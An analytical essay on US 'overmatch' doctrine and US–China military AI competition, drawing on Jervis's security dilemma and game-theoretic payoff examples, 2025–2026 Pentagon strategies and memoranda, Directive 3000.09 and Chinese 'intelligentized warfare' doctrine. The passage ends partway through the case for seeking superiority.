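# Overmatch Doctrines and the Stability of Military AI Competition

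## What overmatch means and how a search for safety can make rivals less safe

Overmatch is a military advantage large enough that the opponent cannot expect to succeed in a fight. The term comes from American defense planning and has named an official aim of United States strategy since 2017. The United States and China are now both building artificial intelligence into their weapons and command systems, and analysts disagree about whether an American attempt to stay far ahead would keep the peace, push China to arm faster, or make a crisis between the two countries more dangerous. Cold War strategists developed most of the concepts used in this debate for missiles, bombers and submarines. The central one is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe, so that the other responds in kind.

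### The official definition and its neighbors

The White House (2017) defined overmatch in the National Security Strategy it published that December as "the combination of capabilities in sufficient scale to prevent enemy success", and wrote that it should also ensure that American troops will "never be in a fair fight". The second demand is stricter, because an army can prevent an enemy's success without being stronger than the enemy, but it must be stronger to rule out a fair fight.

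The rest of the strategy is mostly about being stronger. The White House wanted weapons that "clearly overmatch" those of its adversaries in lethality. It wanted a larger force as well as a more inventive one, because it thought the country had wrongly trusted technology to make up for shrinking numbers. Beyond defense, it wanted overmatch to give the country more weight in diplomacy and the ability to "shape the international environment".

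Overmatch is easy to confuse with denial, which means deterring an attack by making it likely to fail, without seeking general superiority over the attacker. The 2017 strategy conflates the two. Right after defining overmatch, the White House called for deterrence "by denial", which it explained as convincing enemies that they cannot reach their objectives by force. But a country with enough mines, shelters and anti-ship missiles to wreck an invasion fleet can deter by denial even if its own forces would lose any battle on the invader's coast. The White House seems to have partly recognized this, since a page later it asked for ways to "win without assured dominance" in the air, at sea and elsewhere.

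Parity is rough equality, the fair fight that overmatch excludes. The Nation's *Why 'Overmatch' Is Overkill*, a hostile account of the 2017 strategy, calls negotiated parity more sensible and says the designers of the original arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually reached the same conclusion. The United States and Russia later kept nuclear arsenals of about the same size under the 2010 New START treaty. Frank Zagare describes a school of theorists, with Kenneth Waltz as its leading figure, who also defend parity. They hold that equal strength all but guarantees peace when war would be damaging enough.

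Sufficiency means having enough for a particular job and then stopping, whatever the rival owns. The clearest case is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. A country that is sure it can retaliate gains little from more warheads.

These aims differ most in how a planner responds when a rival buys weapons. If the rival buys a hundred missiles, a planner seeking parity buys about a hundred too. A planner seeking sufficiency checks whether the existing force can still do its job, and often buys nothing. A planner seeking denial responds only if the missiles would help an attack succeed, and may respond with concrete shelters and decoys. A planner seeking overmatch buys whatever restores the margin over the rival. Overmatch is also the only one of the four aims that two rivals cannot both reach, because they cannot both be sure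 of winning the same war. They can both achieve denial, for example, if each is able to defeat an invasion by the other.

### The systems in question

Military AI here covers autonomy and AI-assisted command. Autonomy means that a machine carries out part of a mission without a person steering each step. For example, an operator might send a drone to a marked area for one hour with orders to attack only radar vehicles, and the drone then selects its own targets within those limits. AI-assisted command is mostly software. A typical program merges reports from satellites, radars and drones into one picture, then proposes which target to strike with which weapon, and an officer accepts or refuses the proposal.

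*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay on AI and nuclear risk, lists similar uses: pattern recognition, coordination of people and machines, decision aids for commanders, and autonomous platforms. Speed is part of the attraction, because a force that sees and decides faster can act again before its opponent has finished reacting to the previous move.

### Why safety for one can mean danger for another

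Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic statement of the problem. No authority stands above states to enforce promises, so each must protect itself, and many of the ways it can do so threaten other states. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone except burglars. Britain between the world wars had no such option, because it needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but the Japanese were worried about what the fleet could do.

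Jervis concluded that a state cannot escape this problem by becoming more powerful than most others, even if that makes it invulnerable, because its safety gives it a base from which to exploit them. The more vulnerable states grow apprehensive and arm. He preferred "mostly passive" protection, which is nearly the reverse of overmatch as the White House defined it. With such protection, a state would not suffer much if others cheated it, but would still lose a lot if relations broke down altogether, so the others would have some influence over its behavior.

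Governments often don't see how their search for safety affects rivals. At a 1949 hearing, Senator Tom Connally and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that the new NATO treaty could worry only a country that was planning aggression. According to Jervis, a government that reasons this way will take a rival's protest as proof of bad intentions. It will also see no drawback to its weapons except their price, and so will set its security requirements too high.

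### A worked example

Jervis borrowed a story from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets the rabbit, and the rest get nothing. In the version for states, each state likes mutual restraint best, followed by being the only one armed, both being armed, and being the only one unarmed. We can give these outcomes values of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

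| What one state receives | The rival holds back | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 1 |
| It arms | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above one half. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent should hold back (2.8 against 2.6). At 40 percent it should arm (2.4 against 2.2), even though it wants nothing from the rival and would much rather that neither side armed. The rival makes the same calculation, so if it suspects that the first government's confidence has dropped below one half, its own confidence drops too, and both arm.

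Jervis supplied only the order of preferences. The 50 percent threshold comes from spacing the payoffs evenly, and it changes if the payoffs do. If being the only one unarmed is worth 0 instead of 1, because the unarmed state might not survive, a state needs two-thirds confidence that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If that outcome is worth 1.5, one-third is enough. Jervis thought the harm from being exploited drove the security dilemma more strongly than any other payoff. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what their rivals do. His example was the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. An existing lead can therefore be a reason for calm if the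 people who hold it believe it is large enough.

If the value of arming alone rises from 3 to 5 and everything else in the table stays the same, arming is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. That is one more than holding back at every value of *p*. Trust no longer helps, because even a government certain that its rival will hold back does better by arming. Both arm and receive 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the two sides meet only once, arming is the rational choice for both. If they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, restraint can become rational again, because each has future cooperation to lose.

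Much therefore depends on whether the rival reads that payoff as 3 or as 5. A government that announces it must always be far ahead is describing "armed alone" as the result it wants. It may privately prefer mutual restraint and seek the lead only out of fear, but the rival cannot see its motives, and a cautious rival will assume the payoff is 5.

### Offense, defense and the four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things, which combine to give four possible worlds. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to hold one's own. The second is whether states can tell offense from defense, so that a state can buy protection without also buying the means of attack.

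| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what they have. | A security dilemma, but a milder one. Peaceful states of roughly equal power can often find policies that suit both. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may be easy. Peaceful states can show what they are by what they buy, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and an aggressor gives itself away. |

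Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right. Europe before 1914 came nearest to the top left, but mainly because its leaders misjudged their weapons. Generals and ministers had watched Bismarck win quick wars with light losses and expected more of the same, although trenches and machine guns had already given the defense an overwhelming advantage. He argued that if they had understood this, they would have been in the doubly stable world and would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into the enemy's territory.

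Jervis counted mutual second-strike capability as the equivalent of a strong defense, even though nobody can defend cities against nuclear missiles, because an attacker would suffer destruction in return. By the same reasoning, whatever lets a state escape retaliation counts as offensive, including city defenses and the means of hunting missile submarines. Two powers that keep their missiles on submarines nobody can find are in the bottom right of the table, but they move to the bottom left if submarine hunting becomes effective.

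The scheme also bears on the choice between parity and superiority. The theorist Arnold Wolfers had argued that a peaceful state that settles for rough equality may persuade its adversary to do the same. Jervis pointed out in a footnote that this assumes that defense has the advantage. When attack is easier, an equal opponent is still frightening, and the case for wanting a margin is stronger. But the other side will notice the margin. In 1930 Japan asked for 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States held out for 60. The Japanese spokesman said that those extra ten points made an American attack possible, and that his public would suspect the Americans of wanting to keep that option. American naval officers privately agreed with him about how the ratio would affect Japan's position in its home waters.

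In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) do not settle whether military AI favors offense or defense. They expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition, and say that whether this raises the risk of great-power war depends partly on which side the new technologies favor. Offensive and defensive uses of military AI will probably be hard to tell apart. A drone that hunts radar vehicles inside a marked area can protect a coast or open one to invasion. Limiting its range would help, since Jervis treated forces that cannot reach far into enemy territory as more useful for defense. Software that merges sensor reports is even harder for an observer to classify, because the same program can guide an interceptor toward an incoming missile or a missile toward an airfield, and software updates don't show up in satellite photographs the way forts do.

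### Two models that recommend opposite policies

Arming can frighten a peaceful rival, but holding back can embolden an aggressive one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout based on Jervis's 1976 book on misperception, describes both dangers. In the spiral model, where conciliation is safer, one state threatens or punishes another, expecting this to improve the other's behavior. The other state becomes frightened and more belligerent. The first concludes that its punishment was too mild and adds to it, and two countries with minor differences end up near war. In the deterrence model, where firmness is safer, one state makes a concession, and its rival believes the concession was made out of fear and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival does not believe the warning and goes too far.

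A visible lead in military AI therefore removes an aggressor's hope of easy success under one model, but under the other it poses the threat that sets off the spiral.

Which model applies depends on what the rival wants, and theory cannot determine that. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) argued that Cold War spiral theorists and advocates of deterrence disagreed about Soviet intentions rather than about international relations in general. The MIT handout adds that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors. A state that believes its claims are just will not see a concession as weakness, and standing firm against it is more dangerous than it looks.

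One cannot tell the models apart by watching for a spiral. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) gives the example of the United States and Japan, whose exchange of threats in the 1930s worsened until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. This looked like a spiral, but the two governments did want incompatible things. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. The escalation revealed the conflict more than it created it. Another set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception, as distinct from tragic conflicts that grow out of security competition itself. In the example with a payoff of 5, both sides arm even though neither misperceives anything. A Chinese buildup that follows an American one is thus weak evidence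 on its own, since fear, ambition and plain competition can each produce it.

Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because they assume that others can see their good intentions. He quoted Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, who said that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about the Soviets. Perle reasoned that if the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the weapons themselves make a peaceful rival hostile. Jervis advised choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if the guess about intentions is wrong, which means mixing threats with reassurance. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had worked out how to do this.

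### Stability, preemption and preventive attack

Strategists use "stability" for two conditions that need not occur together. Arms race stability is the absence of pressure to answer a rival's weapons with more or different weapons. Jervis linked it to how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the state can spend less than a dollar, each reaction is smaller than the purchase that provoked it, and the race dies out. For instance, if each reaction is half the size of the one before, an initial purchase of $100 leads to one of $50, then $25, and the total never exceeds $200. If each reaction has to be larger than the last, spending keeps growing until budgets limit it.

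Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. It depends on what happens to the side that waits. Unprotected missiles and bombers on open runways are the standard example of instability, because their owner must use them before an attack destroys them, and the enemy knows it. Strategic stability usually covers both conditions, though *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats first-strike pressure as the core of the concept and calls a situation stable if war would start only by someone's deliberate choice.

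Two states can have crisis stability without arms race stability. If both have secure second-strike forces, neither gains by striking first, even in a crisis. But they may keep building weapons because each worries that allies and neutral states will judge its resolve by the size of its arsenal. Jervis reported that argument from the American debate of the 1970s and was not persuaded by it.

A state may strike first for two different reasons. In preemption, it strikes because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Stephen Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example. In a preventive attack, it strikes because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even if it doesn't think the rival is about to attack. Both motives were present in 1914. Governments believed that whoever moved first would gain a major advantage, which made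 the July crisis hard to stop once it was severe. The Germans also believed that they would soon be unable to win quickly. Jervis thought this second belief might have produced a war even without the pressure to preempt.

The distinction matters for overmatch because the two dangers arise at different times. Preemption is a danger during a crisis, when one side's fast targeting software may make the other afraid to wait. The preventive motive can build up over years without a crisis, while one side is still trying to gain a lead and the other can see it coming. A hotline may calm fears of an imminent missile attack, but it does nothing about a long-term shift in power.

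Three questions about military AI therefore need evidence to answer. Does an American drive for a commanding lead make China arm faster than it otherwise would? Does such a lead, or the prospect of one, give either side a reason to strike first? And does the hurry lead militaries to field systems before trials have shown how they fail? Jervis's article does not deal with testing, but the payoff example suggests why the third question belongs with the others. A government that spends a year on trials is holding back for that year, and how much it expects to lose by waiting depends on what it thinks its rival will do in the meantime.

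## What American and Chinese military AI doctrine now says

Since late 2025, American officials have published two different positions on whether the United States seeks a commanding lead. The Pentagon's plan for military AI calls for dominance, but its general defense strategy, issued two weeks later, disclaims any wish to dominate China. The Chinese military has released far less about its plans, so outsiders infer much of Chinese doctrine from the military's newspaper.

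### The AI strategy of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum in which the Department of War (2026) set out to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" by becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, though the older name is still the legal one.

Hegseth did not define "dominance", a word he took from an executive order in which President Trump made global AI dominance a national policy, for the sake of prosperity and "human flourishing" as well as security. In commerce, dominance might mean selling most of the world's AI chips, but in a military plan it is hard to read as anything except an advantage over another country's armed forces, although Hegseth named no country and wrote only of "adversaries". He believed that the United States already leads them and must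 hurry to build on that lead, whereas Jervis thought a lead could be a reason for calm.

Hegseth described the competition as a race five times, once as an "AI arms race", and expected it to last "for the foreseeable future". His rule for running it was "speed wins", and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here could mean getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, as AI researchers use the word, or agreement among offices, as the Pentagon sometimes uses it. On either reading, Hegseth judged delay to be the larger danger. A government in Jervis's stag hunt makes the same judgment when it doubts that its rival will hold back.

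The word "overmatch" occurs once in the memorandum, in a paragraph about how contractors should build software. Hegseth wanted systems made of parts that the Pentagon can replace "at commercial velocity to maintain overmatch", with published interfaces so that one company's part fits into another's product. The Pentagon could then put a newer target-recognition model into a drone without waiting for the drone's manufacturer. Overmatch in the 2017 definition meant having enough capability to prevent an enemy's success, but here it depends on how quickly a military can update its systems, which is harder for a rival to observe than the number of ships.

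Several of Hegseth's orders follow from this. He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release. New contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", which rules out suppliers' own restrictions on military applications. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth listed testing among the areas where he wanted obstacles cleared. He expected the American advantage to come from computing power, capital markets, inventive companies, and two decades of combat data that he thought no other military could replicate.

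### The Pace-Setting Projects

The memorandum also started seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month. The projects had six months, until early July 2026, to hold a first demonstration for their future users. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks a wider set of AI efforts by speed and impact. Two of the seven projects mostly concern general access and office work. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents automates administrative tasks. The other five concern autonomy, command or deterrence.

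Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies in a competition to find, test and expand new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other, so that one person can direct many. In the competition, several teams might each try a different way of overwhelming an air defense battery with cheap drones, and the most effective method would then spread to other units.

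Agent Network comes closest to the core of command. It develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps toward a goal on their own, for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, choosing a weapon, striking and checking the damage. Hegseth called the purpose "battle management and decision support". The word "support" suggests that an officer still decides, though "execution" suggests that the agents would do more than advise. Hegseth did not specify which steps a person must approve.

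Ender's Foundry builds simulations with the stated aim of keeping the United States ahead of adversaries that also use AI. Developers and combat units would both feed results into the simulated battles and learn from them.

Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence, which is knowledge of how an enemy's equipment works, into weapons "in hours not years". Analysts might take apart a captured drone, discover how it navigates, and have engineers send a jamming update to units the same day. If this succeeds, it will shorten the time between one side's action and the other's response. A rival would have less time to learn whether a new American capability was aimed at it before deciding how to respond, even if the responses were no larger.

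Hegseth described Project Grant in one cryptic sentence, saying it would change deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". He seems to have meant that the military now stations forces and guesses whether they deter anyone, and that it should instead apply pressure, measure the reaction and adjust. The results would be hard to interpret, because a rival's decision to arm under pressure does not by itself show whether it is frightened or ambitious.

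### From overmatch to denial in the national strategies

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (November 2025) makes it a priority to deter a conflict over Taiwan, "ideally by preserving military overmatch". China claims the self-governing island, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced computer chips and separates the seas of Northeast Asia from those of Southeast Asia.

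With the word "ideally", the White House conceded that the United States might have to manage with less than overmatch. On the next page it promised forces able to deny aggression anywhere in the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. It also wanted allies to help prevent a balance of forces so unfavorable that defending Taiwan would be impossible. A military could meet both aims and still fall far short of overmatch.

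The word "preserving" is also odd. One page before the Taiwan passage, the White House wrote that the country should "restore a military balance favorable to the United States" and its allies in the region. If the balance needs restoring, there is no overmatch to preserve. The two passages may refer to different measures, such as submarines in one and missiles in the other, or different offices may have written them. Either way, the strategy leaves unclear whether the United States is defending a lead or trying to regain one. The difference matters for judging the preventive motive, which is strongest when a lead is expected but not yet achieved.

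The Department of War published its own strategy, the *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), on January 23, 2026. Michael Mazza, an analyst of Asian security, pointed out in the Taipei Times that it no longer mentioned Taiwan or military overmatch against China, and neither "Taiwan" nor "overmatch" appears in the text. The department said its goal was "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". It wanted to use "a strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain to keep anyone from dominating the United States or its allies. It also proposed wider contacts with the Chinese military to support strategic stability.

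The January 23 strategy mentions AI only once, as a technology for improving arms production. It does not mention that the department had declared itself in an AI arms race, although the department had issued the AI memorandum only two weeks earlier and the two documents share a slogan about replacing utopian idealism with hard-nosed realism.

The strategy does go beyond denial. The department wanted a "favorable" balance of military power in the region, meaning one tilted toward the United States rather than parity. It also wanted the ability to carry out devastating strikes anywhere in the world. Like the White House, it called for Golden Dome, a planned missile defense of the American homeland, which would count as offensive under Jervis's scheme.

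It is uncertain how much the strategy's omission of the word "Taiwan" matters. In *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Bonny Lin and Brian Hart noted that American officials had given China similar reassurances in private but had not put them in recent strategies. They suggested that the Pentagon was being cautious before President Trump's expected visit to China in April. They also thought that a denial defense along the island chain would still cover Taiwan.

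The public text may not be the whole strategy, either. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* explains that such documents are normally unclassified summaries of longer secret ones, though it is unclear whether a secret version exists this time. Classified interim guidance from March 2025 reportedly made a sudden Chinese seizure of Taiwan the department's "sole pacing scenario", the one case against which it measures its forces, and set the task of denying China the island. If that report is accurate, the Pentagon was planning around denial well before the White House wrote of overmatch.

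A scholar at the China Institute of International Studies, quoted by Lin and Hart, called the new wording a "significant softening of U.S. rhetoric" but did not think the United States had relaxed its efforts to contain China. Jervis would have expected roughly this reading from a cautious rival, since forces built for dominance stay in place after the language changes.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

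In a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico, Virginia, on September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct operations, while services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and buy equipment. The new command would have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), so it could take on some of the buying and training as well as the fighting. Hegseth drew the idea from the war in Ukraine, which he thought showed the value of a system built to adapt quickly more than the value of any type of drone.

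Creating the command requires legislation, but a team called Project Agincourt is already preparing it. The team is led by Owen West, who is on leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Vincent (2026) obtained their timetable, dated November 30, and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president a candidate for commander by January 7, and reach initial operational capability, a first usable version of the command, by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not pass a law, they wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon might then open a command with fewer powers than Hegseth announced.

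The approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means forcing an opponent to spend more on countering a weapon than the weapon costs. A $30,000 drone does this if the enemy has to fire a $1 million interceptor at it. Such drones could help overrun an opponent or sink an invasion fleet, so the mission fits both overmatch and denial. The project's name refers to the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows defeated a larger French one. Vincent added that France went on to win the war, which Hegseth had left out.

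### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, along with less autonomous ones. The weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

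That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often think it does. A commander who sends out a radar-hunting drone exercises judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The directive also does not ban any category of weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out.

Its requirements are mostly procedural. Developers have to show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, stays within limits of time and place, allows people to stop it, and resists enemy tampering. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The Department of Defense described this review as an addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon receives. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles.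 The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked him what he would do if the new text shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

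The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use it to sharpen the directive's definitions. It is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon met its early September deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version whose contents are known. Congress may also set limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on the subject.

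Even without a revision, the directive may be less secure than its procedures suggest. It is department policy rather than statute, and Hegseth gave his Barrier Removal Board the power to waive non-statutory requirements. His January memorandum does not mention the directive, but the board's waiver power has no exception for it.

### Intelligentized warfare

The Chinese military uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for warfare in which AI is central to weapons, command and planning. In Chinese military theory, this is the third stage of warfare. Armies gain their advantage from engines, armor and firepower in the first stage, mechanized warfare, and from networks that connect sensors to precision weapons in the second, informatized warfare. In the third, machines take over part of the work of interpreting sensor data and choosing a response, so the advantage goes to the side that understands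 and decides faster. China's leaders have told the armed forces to pursue all three together because the military had not finished the earlier stages when the third began.

The theory holds that this change is happening to war in general. A military that accepts the theory has reason to invest heavily in AI even if it has no plan for superiority, because it expects an army still in the second stage to lose to one in the third. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader and the head of its armed forces, called for an "intelligent military system". The phrase describes a kind of force and does not, by itself, set a margin of superiority over any other country.

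Chinese military writers also insist that a human commander must make the final decision. The best evidence of how often they say this comes from the *People's Liberation Army Daily* (*PLA Daily*), the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or the Communist Party's control of the military.

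| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirming the commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

In these articles, AI sorts information, drafts options and helps the commander choose. The commander may delegate limited tasks to a machine but keeps the power to intervene. The usual argument for human control is that only a person can bear the risks of war and answer for them. Lim interprets the rising count as a sign that the commitment to human control has held up while the paper's coverage of AI has grown more enthusiastic.

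The numbers support that reading, though less strongly than the 3.4-fold increase suggests. Articles that connect AI with command roughly tripled over the same years, so most of the growth in affirmations could have come from the paper writing more about AI in command rather than insisting more on the human role. Even in 2025, only about one AI article in sixteen contained the affirmation, though many of the others probably dealt with subjects where final authority is not at issue.

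Lim acknowledges the limits of his method. He searched the full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop", and neither a person nor an automated classifier sorted the articles. The counts show how often the newspaper frames the subject in a certain way, but they are not based on a close reading of each article. The search can miss articles that make the point in unusual words, and it might count ones that describe a foreign army's rules. Because everything in the newspaper has official authorization, the counts are good evidence of the position the military wants to present. They cannot show what officers privately believe or how much freedom Chinese engineers give a weapon. The newspaper's position also does not bind Chinese weapons programs the way Directive 3000.09 binds American ones.

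Lim adds that the military is running out of the experienced commanders whom the newspaper describes as irreplaceable. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior commanders with substantial operational experience. Of the six men whom Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, one remains, and he has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his generals and hopes that machines will compensate for them. This is an inference about Xi's motives that cannot be tested with the article counts. If it is right, officers may rely on AI advice more than the official line suggests, since a commander with little experience has less basis for overruling a machine.

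### Russia

Russia has a smaller place in this competition. The Department of War called it a "persistent but manageable" threat to NATO's eastern members and left most of the conventional defense of Europe to the Europeans. It was more concerned about Russia's nuclear arsenal, the world's largest, and about the undersea, space and cyber weapons that could reach the United States. The best-known Russian statement on AI dates from 2017, when President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in the field would rule the world, and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of its European and Canadian opponents' economies combined, so preventing another country's monopoly is a more realistic goal for it than leading the field.

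### Who seeks superiority, and in what

American officials seek superiority most plainly in technology. Hegseth wants dominance in military AI, and in the Quantico speech he called for "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come". The White House wants to "preserve and advance" the American advantage in fields including AI and autonomous systems. Their geographic aims are narrower. The White House rejected global domination as an "ill-fated concept", and the Department of War promised military dominance only in the Western Hemisphere. Along the First Island Chain, it asked for enough strength to make an attack fail.

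These positions are compatible if the technological lead is a means to denial. A Pentagon planner could argue that China would have the advantage of fighting close to home, so the United States needs much better drones and software just to stop an invasion. But Hegseth's memorandum on the AI program names no region or mission whose defense would be enough, and it measures success by speed. A Chinese planner therefore has little reason to assume that the United States will keep the software within the limits of the defense strategy.

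China's public doctrine looks more like an effort to catch up. In its 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government wrote that its military still lagged far behind the world's leading forces and warned of a growing technological gap. The stress on human command is a rule for how officers should use AI, and China could follow it whether it was ahead or behind. China does not openly call for superiority, but this is weak evidence of restraint because a military that is closing a gap has good reasons not to reveal what it will do afterward. Xi's goal is a "world-class" military by the middle of the century, and China's leaders have not said whether that means equal to the American military or better.

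## The case for seeking superiority

Supporters of military superiority want stability as much as its critics do, but they think the balance is most stable when it heavily favors the country that wants to keep things as they are. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, has made this case most fully. He built on the ideas of William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's weapons development in the late 1970s and later became secretary of defense. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has extended the case to AI, and Hegseth's Pentagon repeats parts of it.

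### Perry's holding strategy

An offset strategy is a plan to cancel a rival's military advantage, such as larger numbers, with better technology and new ways of fighting. In 1977 the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armored carriers as the United States. Perry recalled in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997) that NATO had no conceivable way to match those numbers, so relying on technology was "simply a necessity".

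In the same year, Perry described offsets, containment and deterrence as parts of a "holding strategy". Manea (2018) raised this remark with Work in an interview, in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*. Perry thought the strategy had prevented another world war and contained Soviet expansion until the Soviet system collapsed from its own contradictions, but he did not think it had changed the conditions that produced the Cold War. In this view, superiority makes war unattractive until the rival changes.

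Work told Manea that his own program, the Third Offset, might be a holding strategy toward Russia, whose economy and population had poor prospects, but was more of a hedge against China. The reason is partly economic. Work and Greg Grant wrote in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019) that the Soviet economy at its peak was only about 40 percent the size of the American one, while China's had reached 63 percent by 2017. If China is not going to collapse, the United States has to keep its lead indefinitely or wait for Chinese aims to change.

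After the 1991 Gulf War, Perry began to speak of "force dominance" rather than of offsetting an enemy's advantage. US forces had crushed an Iraqi force of about equal size with weapons designed to offset superior Soviet numbers. Because the same weapons can offset a larger army or dominate an equal one, a rival cannot tell from the weapons which their owner intends.

### Expected defeat as a deterrent

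The simplest argument for superiority is that rivals will not attack if they expect to lose. Work and Grant wrote that "the stronger the perceived conventional overmatch, the stronger one's conventional deterrence posture". They thought this mattered most against nuclear powers, because a weak conventional defense invites probing, which could lead to open fighting and then to nuclear use. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) relies on the same link when it calls AI essential to "reestablishing deterrence".

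The argument depends on three assumptions: the rival's leaders weigh their chances before attacking, they can see the American lead, and they would rather live with the present situation than lose a war. The third is the least certain. If the rival values victory at 10, defeat at −10, and not fighting at 0, attacking is better than not fighting only when the chance of victory is above 50 percent. An American lead that cuts that chance from 60 percent to 30 percent should therefore prevent the war.

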